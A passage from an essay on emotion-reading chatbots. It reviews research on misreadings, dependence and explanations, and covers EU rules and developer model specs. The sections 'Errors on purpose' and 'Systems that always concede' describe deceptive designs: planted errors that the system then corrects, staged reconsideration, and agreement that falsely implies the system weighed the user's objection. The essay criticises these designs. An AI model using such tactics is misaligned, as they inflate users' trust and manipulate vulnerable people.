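Misreadings could also protect people from dependence by driving them away. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feeling Machines* that trust in emotional AI is fragile, especially when a system responds badly to an intimate disclosure. Their position paper offers no new data on this point.

Some of Fang and colleagues' data fit the argument. The language model they used to label the chatbot's messages flagged a failure to notice that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in 3.2% of messages in text chats and 14.2% of those in chats with the engaging voice. Yet the engaging voice went with less dependence than text. This is the closest any of these studies came to counting misreadings, but it isn't very close. The labels didn't come from the users, the voice chatbot may simply have interrupted people, and typing differs from talking in many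 other ways.

Research on Replika suggests that people can keep using a chatbot even when they have bad experiences with it. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 mental health posts from the app's Reddit forum, written under 500 usernames between 2017 and 2021. They found harmful or negative experiences in 218 posts and positive ones in 144. They use "emotional dependence" for an excessive attachment in which people want to continue despite dissatisfaction or distress. The harms included inappropriate responses to users in need, which would include some misreadings, but they didn't count misreadings separately or compare them with what users felt.

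Their main finding was that dependent users took on a role, coming to believe that Replika had needs and emotions of its own that they had to attend to. This gives users a reason to stay even if Replika doesn't understand them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a woman whose companion repeatedly asked her every morning whether she really loved him.

Other users stay even though they feel ignored. *From Reliance to Overreliance* quotes one who told a companion, "I feel like you're not listening, and I'm completely heartbroken." Attachment can also outlast a much larger change in how a companion behaves. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, Replika removed erotic role play in 2023 after a ban by Italy's data protection authority. Users mourned companions that now answered in corporate-sounding scripts, and they threatened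 to delete the app even though they still had feelings for their companions.

This evidence doesn't show how common such loyalty is, because Laestadius and colleagues found their posts by searching for words such as "lonely" and "depressed", and people who had deleted Replika after a week were unlikely to be on the forum. Misreadings could drive people away before they become attached, but hurt attached users without making them leave. That would reconcile the two sets of findings, but nobody has tested it.

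### People with no other listener

The best defence of these systems is that some users would otherwise have no one to talk to. A nurse's friends may be asleep or at work when she finishes a night shift, and some people have nobody to call at any hour. For them, regular use of even an imperfect system may be sensible. Heavy users may also be lonely for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, such as a divorce or a move to a new city.

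People don't seem eager to replace human listeners. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe an "AI empathy choice paradox". Participants rated empathetic replies from AI as better than those from humans and felt more heard and cared for, but they preferred to receive empathy from a human. Even replies from trained crisis responders usually scored lower than the AI's. Frequent AI users were no more willing than others to choose empathy from AI.

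One explanation is that it matters who offers the empathy, not just what they say. For example, a friend who listens at midnight gives up sleep to do it. This explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, in which people rated the same AI-written replies as better, and were more willing to return, if they believed a human had written them. Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available, which would make it a supplement to human company.

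The defence is right that much of the evidence on heavy use does not show that the use causes harm. Fang and colleagues found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But they randomly assigned the format and topic, not how long people talked, and they had no group without a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users of Character.AI spent less time with people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. But they measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so users could have turned to the app because they already saw fewer people.

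Two findings make the defence less convincing. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for people's mental or social health, although the participants were ordinary adults rather than people who lacked listeners. Loneliness also can't explain the shift away from human listeners that Shi and colleagues report, because participants were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics or not. The shift is compatible with the paradox, since people may prefer humans at first but less so as they use the system.

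People with no one else to talk to have the strongest case for using such a system, but they are also the most exposed to its errors. If the chatbot tells the nurse she is angry with her sister when she is really ashamed, a friend might notice the mistake. Without such a friend, she can check the reading only against her own impression.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

The table shows how far the main studies are from testing whether misreadings lead to dependence.

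| Study | What counted as dependence | Closest thing to a measure of misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Distress at separation, feeling of need, compulsive use | Automatic labels for messages that missed discomfort or distress |
| Kirk and colleagues | Sadness at parting, reliance | Users' ratings of how well the AI understood them |
| Cheng and colleagues | Stated intention to return | None |
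| Laestadius and colleagues | Wanting to continue despite harm | Users' accounts of inappropriate responses |
| Suh and colleagues | Problematic use | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Continued and more intensive use | None |

To supply the missing link, researchers would have to control the errors. Participants could rate their feelings privately before each conversation, and the software could then give the chatbot either the true rating or a false one. The experiment would need four randomly assigned groups:

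- The chatbot always gets the true rating.
- It gets a false rating on some days and never corrects itself.
- It gets a false rating on the same number of days, then corrects itself unprompted.
- It gets a false rating equally often, but corrects itself only after the user explains.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether misreadings drive people away, so researchers would have to count dropouts as an outcome rather than discard them as missing data. Comparing the second and third would show whether a correction makes people more dependent. A difference between the third and fourth would suggest that explaining oneself matters, although some users in the fourth group would never see a correction because they would never object.

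Each week, participants would fill in a dependence scale and choose whether to discuss a real problem with the chatbot or a person. Researchers could switch the chatbot off for the final week to test whether participants were losing the habit of naming their own feelings. Participants would rate their mood twice, a few minutes apart, and say how sure they were. If relying on the chatbot had weakened their judgment, their ratings should be less consistent and less confident than at the start, and the decline should be larger than in a fifth group that had only kept a diary.

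The differences between formats in Fang and colleagues' experiment were around 0.1 points on a five-point scale. If scores varied as much as they did there (a standard deviation of 0.73) and people's first scores explained half of the variation in their last ones, an experiment would need about 420 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Five groups would take 2,100 people, slightly more than Kirk and colleagues recruited for their four-week trial.

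A month-long experiment may be too short to detect dependence. In the five-week experiment that preceded Suh and colleagues' follow-up, people who used AI for emotional conversations grew more attached to it, but their dependence didn't measurably increase. A longer experiment, however, would expose people to deliberate misreadings for longer. Some misreadings would be reasonable to test, such as telling a tired volunteer that she sounds angry, but it wouldn't be acceptable to tell a desperate volunteer that she only sounds tired.

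## How an honest system would present and correct its readings

Chatbots already comment on people's moods, so their designers can't wait for that experiment. They have to decide whether a system should infer feelings at all, how to word a reading, how much confidence to show, how to correct a mistake, what to remember and what record to give the user. In this section, a design is honest if someone who takes its words at face value ends up with calibrated trust. A system can fail that test without saying anything false, for example by apologising so gracefully that the user expects better readings from then on.

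### Whether to infer at all

The nurse asked for something to cook, and the system can suggest a pasta recipe without knowing whether she is angry. One cautious proposal is that a system should comment on a user's feelings only when it is likely enough to be right. Suppose a correct comment benefits the user by *b*, a wrong one harms her by *c*, and silence has no effect. If the reading is right with probability *p*, the average net benefit of commenting is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only when *p* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a misreading does twice as much harm as a correct reading does good, the system has to be right more than two times in three.

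By this rule, the system in the PAIR study would have passed on valence but failed on arousal. It put valence on the correct side, low or high, in 78% of sessions, but arousal in only 62%. It could have told the nurse that she seemed to be having a bad evening, but not that she was angry rather than tired. Even that is generous, because she typed one line, while PAIR's participants described an event in a few sentences.

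A cautious system can fail to help someone who needs it. If a check-in does 20 times as much good for a person in despair as it does harm to anyone else, the threshold for checking in drops to a 1/21 probability of despair, or about 5%. A system acting on odds that low will usually be wrong, so it should ask the person how she feels rather than tell her.

Language models appear to form something like a reading of the user's emotions whether or not designers want them to, but designers can control what the system does with it. If a reading changes the advice without the user knowing, the user can't object, but a chatbot that announced every change of tone would be tiresome. A reasonable compromise is to let unspoken readings affect the tone of a reply but not its substance.

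### How to word a reading

An honest system could ask the nurse, "That was a short message. Are you annoyed, or just worn out?" rather than tell her, "You're angry." The question shows her what the system noticed and offers guesses specific enough to reject. The evidence for this wording is indirect. Wearers of the Ripple shirt rarely questioned its unlabelled stripes, so vagueness does little to protect users from wrong readings. People in the experiment by Hollis and colleagues moved towards whichever label they saw, so offering two labels should weaken the influence of each, though nobody seems to have compared these wordings on real misreadings.

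When she comes back and asks what she is feeling, the system could ask for her own word before offering one, so that its guess doesn't influence her answer. But she asked because she had no word, and a question in return may feel like a refusal. A choice between "angry" and "tired" can also keep her from considering other labels, and neither helps if she is ashamed. Asking what her sister said may work better, because it gets new evidence that only she can provide.

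### How much confidence to show

Someone who is unsure of her feelings has to decide how much weight to give the machine's reading. In the idealised model used earlier for combining two noisy measurements, the right weight depends on her typical error and the machine's. If hers is 1 point and the machine's is 1.5, she should move 31% of the way towards its reading. If she mistakenly believes the machine's error is 0.5, she will move 80% of the way. So the obvious proposal is to tell her the machine's actual typical error for each kind of judgment.

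A general warning isn't enough. Jones and colleagues told all their participants that the model might be wrong, yet most of those who were unsure of an answer still adopted the model's. Showing confidence can also mislead people. Springer and Whittaker cite research in which people thought better of a system merely because it displayed how confident it was.

The figure also has to come from tests on people like the user. In AttuneBench the models scored lower for participants with a mental health diagnosis, so an average error rate would have been too low for that group. This testing is expensive, and many users won't read the result. They may take in plain words more readily than a percentage. If true, a statement like "I'm usually right about whether people feel good or bad, but often wrong about whether they're tired or angry" would have given the nurse most of the information she needed.

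### What explanations did to the E-meter's users

An explanation should help too, because a user who knows how a system reached its reading can judge whether the method makes sense. Springer and Whittaker tested this with a new version of the E-meter. The earlier meter moved at random, but this one used a simple statistical model trained on 6,249 short entries in which 164 people had described their experiences and rated their moods. The model learned a positive or negative weight for each of 600 words and combined the weights into a score. On entries not used in training, it accounted for a quarter of the variation in mood, and its average error was equivalent to about 16 points on the meter's 100-point scale.

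One version showed only a gauge, which filled with green or emptied towards red as the person typed. The other also coloured each word that affected the gauge, green for positive and orange or red for negative, so users could see nearly the whole calculation.

In the first study, 12 students wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience while thinking aloud. Six saw the colours as they typed, and the other six saw them only at the end, after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student in the second group had called the meter inaccurate and untrustworthy. The colours showed that it scored words one at a time. This did not make the reading any more accurate, but the student could now explain that a passage about a best friend's arrest had looked positive because it mentioned "my best friend". The colours undermined another student's theory of how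 the meter worked. That student said, "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart."

To quantify this in a second study, Springer and Whittaker randomly assigned 41 people recruited online to one version or the other. This time the gauge-only group never saw the colours. Everyone rated how positive their writing was, how positive the meter had judged it to be, and how accurate the meter was. The difference between the first two ratings measures expectation violation.

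| What users saw | Users | Correlation between mismatch and perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge only | 23 | −.90 |
| Gauge and coloured words | 18 | −.18 |

People who saw only the gauge judged the meter almost entirely by whether it agreed with them. That link was nearly absent among people who saw the coloured words. This second group had only eighteen people, so its true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −.59 to .32, but the difference between the two groups is too large to be chance.

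People who saw the coloured words rated the meter as more accurate than people who saw only the gauge did when the mismatch was large, and as less accurate when it was small. The ratings cross at a mismatch of 1.3 or 1.6 points on a seven-point scale, depending on whether two entries in the published results were swapped, as they seem to have been. These comparisons are between different people, so they don't show that anyone's opinion changed during the study.

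The comments show both effects. One person complained that the meter rated "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled", yet concluded that "it actually did a good job on the whole". Others whose overall score was about right were put off by how the meter rated individual words, or by discovering that it ignored context. Seventeen of the 41 had changed their writing to influence the meter, but this had no detectable effect on how accurate they thought it was.

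### Why an explanation can protect a wrong reading

A large mismatch means that, by the writer's own account, the meter had misjudged the text, and these misreadings are where the explanation went with higher ratings. The colours didn't change the score or improve the model, so better readings can't explain the higher ratings. Users learned why the meter had gone wrong, and an error seems easier to forgive when it comes with a reason. Similarly, "I thought you were angry because your message was short and in lower case" would be a true account of how the chatbot misread the nurse, but she might still come away thinking that it reads people carefully.

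There is a more charitable interpretation of the lower ratings. A single match is weak evidence that a system is accurate in general, yet the published results imply that people who saw only the gauge rated a perfect match about 7 out of 7. That is far too high for a model that accounts for a quarter of the variation in mood. The coloured words let people see how crude the method was, so some of the lower ratings were probably an improvement. But the explanation didn't help people tell a good reading from a bad one, which the nurse needs to do when she has one reading in front of her.

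Springer and Whittaker conclude that transparency may make a system that is usually right seem less accurate and one that is often wrong seem more accurate. They suggest that people expect an explanation when something has gone wrong and find one odd otherwise. This may be sound advice for raising ratings, but a company that followed it would explain only its system's failures and leave users worse at judging how reliable the system is. Springer and Whittaker acknowledge the ethical problem, saying that designers need to correct users' false beliefs about how a system works. Their users also had little at stake, because the score had no consequences.

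### Showing more only on request

Hiding the explanation causes a different error. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 74 people use both versions of the E-meter. Beforehand, participants expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they split 37 to 37 over which they would rather use again, and they trusted both about equally. Thirteen called the colours distracting, although workload questionnaire scores showed no difference between the versions.

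About a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge said they did so because it considered their writing as a whole. They were mistaken, since both versions used the same word weights. Because the plain gauge showed them less, they assumed the system was more sophisticated than it was.

More detail didn't always give students a more accurate understanding of the model. The model gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight, which fits research linking frequent use of "I" with low mood, but several students took this for a mistake.

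As a remedy, Springer and Whittaker proposed disclosing information in stages, but they did not test this design. The E-meter would first show only the overall score. One press of the button would show a sentence on how it works, a second would show the few words that mattered most, and further presses would show the remaining words and then the data and the model. One student had already tried to press the button again, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

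Its weakness is that people press the button when they are curious or suspicious. Someone who has accepted a wrong reading is neither, so she stays on the first screen, the version that led people to overestimate the machine. A better first screen would show the system's main limitation along with the score and leave the rest of the explanation behind the button. For the E-meter, the limitation could be "scores single words and ignores context", and for a text chatbot, "can't hear your voice".

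### Three replies to one misreading

The same principle applies to corrections. Suppose the nurse has just objected that she isn't angry and has been up for twenty hours. The chatbot could answer in any of these ways:

- "I'm so sorry, I completely misjudged you. Now I really see how exhausted you are, and I won't make that mistake again."
- "Correction: tired, not angry. Here's a ten-minute pasta."
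- "Thanks for telling me. I took a short message for anger, and from typing alone I often can't tell that from tiredness. Here's a ten-minute pasta."

The warm apology presents her exhaustion as the chatbot's insight, although she told it she was exhausted. The promise is worse because it could raise her trust without making the chatbot more accurate. If the chatbot is still right about only 60% of curt messages, but she believes the promise and expects it to be right every time, her trust is 40 percentage points too high.

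The bare correction rightly makes no claim about the future, but it omits who found the mistake. The nurse knows tonight. If she rereads the conversation in a month, though, the word "correction" may lead her to think the system checks its own work.

From the third reply, she learns that the repair depended on her and that the next reading of this kind may be no better. In the earlier formula for final accuracy, this suggests a low *a* for telling tiredness from anger and a *d* that is high only when she objects. The reply doesn't affect her trust in the chatbot's other judgments. A system should say "I often can't tell" only if that is true of it, but PAIR's weak arousal estimates suggest that it would be true of many systems.

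This reply has drawbacks. It is longer, the nurse is tired, and by the fifth evening she will have stopped reading the caveat. The E-meter results also suggest that an explanation given with a wrong reading might raise her trust, however modest its wording. To find out, a company would have to ask users how often they expect the system's first readings to be right, and compare their answers with how often those readings are right. If it asked users which reply they liked best, they would probably choose the first one.

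An honest system can still be warm. In the experiment with the robot Temi, most people preferred the adapted apology but didn't trust the robot more because of it. The chatbot could honestly add that twenty hours sounds brutal, as long as it doesn't claim to have inferred that.

When a system corrects its reading unprompted, it should name the evidence for the change. For example, "You mention a night shift, so perhaps you're tired rather than annoyed" lets the user judge whether the change makes sense. Without new evidence, the system should usually keep its reading or ask, because reconsidering has often made models less accurate.

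### Errors on purpose

If users warm to a system that corrects itself, a company could make it err on purpose. The company would have a motive, since in the typing studies a planted and corrected misspelling raised people's expectations of how helpful an agent would be. A planted misreading would be a more serious deception. When the nurse sees a real repair, she can reasonably expect more repairs. But a system that plants an error already has the right answer, so the repair can't fail and isn't evidence that the system would catch a real mistake.

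A reasonable argument for planting errors is that many users trust these systems too much, and an occasional error would remind them to check. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. But screeners know about the practice, and the software identifies the fake weapons afterwards. A chatbot could run announced drills on the same terms. Planting misreadings in secret might reduce users' excessive trust in its first readings, but would give them too much confidence in its corrections. It might also change the feeling itself, since people's reports can shift towards the label they are given.

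Staging can be subtler than a planted error. A chatbot that writes "hmm, let me think about that again" before an answer it already had is only pretending to reconsider. Springer and Whittaker cite a study in which animations that only simulated transparency made people overconfident in systems that made errors.

### Systems that always concede

The case for always accepting a user's correction is stronger for feelings than for facts, because the user's own word is usually the best evidence of what they feel. Sometimes resisting corrections wouldn't help much, since the system has no good way to tell when it should.

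The reply "You're right, I can see that now" implies that the system weighed the user's objection and found it convincing. If the system accepts every objection, that is false, and the user will mistake its agreement for a second opinion. "I'll take your word for it" describes the same behaviour accurately. A system that always defers to users about their feelings can therefore be honest if it makes clear that it is deferring.

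Two limits on accepting the user's account seem necessary. The chatbot can accept what the nurse says she feels without agreeing that her sister behaved badly, which is a claim about somebody else. And if a message suggests that someone may be in danger, the chatbot can politely accept her denial and still give her a number to call. Its suspicion would usually be wrong, but even a small chance of danger is enough to justify a check-in.

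### What to remember

The nurse's correction helps on later evenings only if the system keeps it. Many corrections in PAIR didn't last, so a system that writes "I'll remember that" should save a note and show it to her. The note should record an event in her own terms, such as "Tuesday: short message, tired after a night shift", rather than generalize from one evening to a character trait, such as "Gets snappy when tired".

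Systems can also learn too much from a correction. Suppose the chatbot's belief that a curt message from her means anger is Beta(6,4), which has an average of 60%. One correction changes it to Beta(6,5), or about 55%, so anger is still the more likely reading. If the chatbot started reading every curt message as tiredness, it would miss her anger after the row with her sister, so "I'll bear that in mind" is a fair promise for it to make.

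The notes a system keeps about a user are intimate and go out of date. They also change how the system behaves, so what she learned a month ago about judging it may no longer apply. She should be able to delete the notes, although this also removes evidence of how often the system was wrong.

### A record the user can check

The last proposal is a history that lists each reading, the words that prompted it, what the user said she felt, and whether she or the system caught any error. It would include separate scores for first and final readings. The best evidence for it concerns factual questions rather than emotions. Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the correct answers relied less on a bad assistant than people who didn't.

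A history of readings can be used to check the machine's accuracy only if the user reported her feeling before she saw the machine's guess. The history also has to mark unchecked readings as unchecked, because counting silence as agreement would overcount the correct readings, as the user did in the earlier example of 100 readings.

An accuracy rate based on only a few checked readings is also imprecise. If 14 of her first 20 checked readings were right, the system's true rate could plausibly be anything from 46% to 88%, so the log should show a range or leave out the rate until more readings have been checked.

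The Fitbit study suggests that most people won't read the record. The chatbot could instead bring up an entry when it is relevant. If the nurse asks what she is feeling, for instance, the chatbot could remind her that its last guess was wrong. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since an employer, an insurer or a former partner might want to see a dated record of someone's moods. Keeping the record on her own phone would reduce that risk, but would make it harder for the company to learn its own error rate.

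### What the law requires

In the European Union, employers and schools don't have the first of these choices, because the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban protects job applicants as well as staff. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. The medical exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring or detecting burnout, so the nurse's hospital couldn't use it to justify monitoring her voice for strain.

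The Commission limits the ban, and the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, to readings from biometric data such as faces, voices and heartbeats. These rules cover inference from the way a person types, but not from written text alone. An employer could therefore have software infer anger from the nurse's written words without breaching the ban, but not from the rhythm of her typing.

Parts of the ban's scope remain unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* asks whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only incidentally, such as a meeting transcription tool, and whether a mood counts as an emotion. It also points out that signs of fatigue can be mistaken for signs of emotion. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so software that detects it is exempt even though it may analyze the same face.

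Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition outside work and school have had to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, which summarises the European Commission's final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must get this notice by their first exposure, for example in a pop-up before a game that captures their expressions. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the notice need not explain the system's purpose. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company can comply without revealing how often the system's readings are wrong.

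That duty doesn't apply to a text-only chatbot, but its provider must make sure that people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission expects this to help people calibrate their trust. Disclosure won't be enough by itself, since people in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues readily deferred to a model even though nearly all of them could tell it was an AI.

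A package of amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the package left the date for both duties to inform at 2 August. But it postponed the stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition where the Act doesn't ban it. These rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

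The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (May 2026) do not specifically classify companion chatbots that work through language as high-risk, but one that infers emotions from voice or video calls may be. A smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood is high-risk even if nobody else sees the results. A microphone might help a chatbot tell tiredness from anger, but a developer who added one for that purpose could take on legal duties that a less accurate text-only rival avoids.

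Rules elsewhere deal more directly with companions. China's measures, described earlier, address distress and crises. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. These provisions cover disclosure and emergencies, but not an everyday misreading like the nurse's.

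### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for their own models. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to be calibrated about its confidence and to avoid even white lies. Secretly planting a misreading would seem to conflict with both documents, as would telling a user "now I really see how exhausted you are". The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a model may behave differently. Huang and Zhang found that two Anthropic models handled users' objections very differently.

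Under the constitution, Claude can accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. When someone relies on it for emotional support, it should also show that it cares about them having other sources of support. The endorsement test is sensible for most tasks. For example, most people who ask for a recipe don't want to be taught to cook. The test is harder to apply to readings of emotion. The nurse might endorse asking a chatbot what she feels after a row with her sister, but her answer depends on how accurate she thinks it is. If the chatbot's graceful correction of a mistake has led her to overestimate its accuracy, she could endorse on reflection a habit that she would drop if she saw its record.
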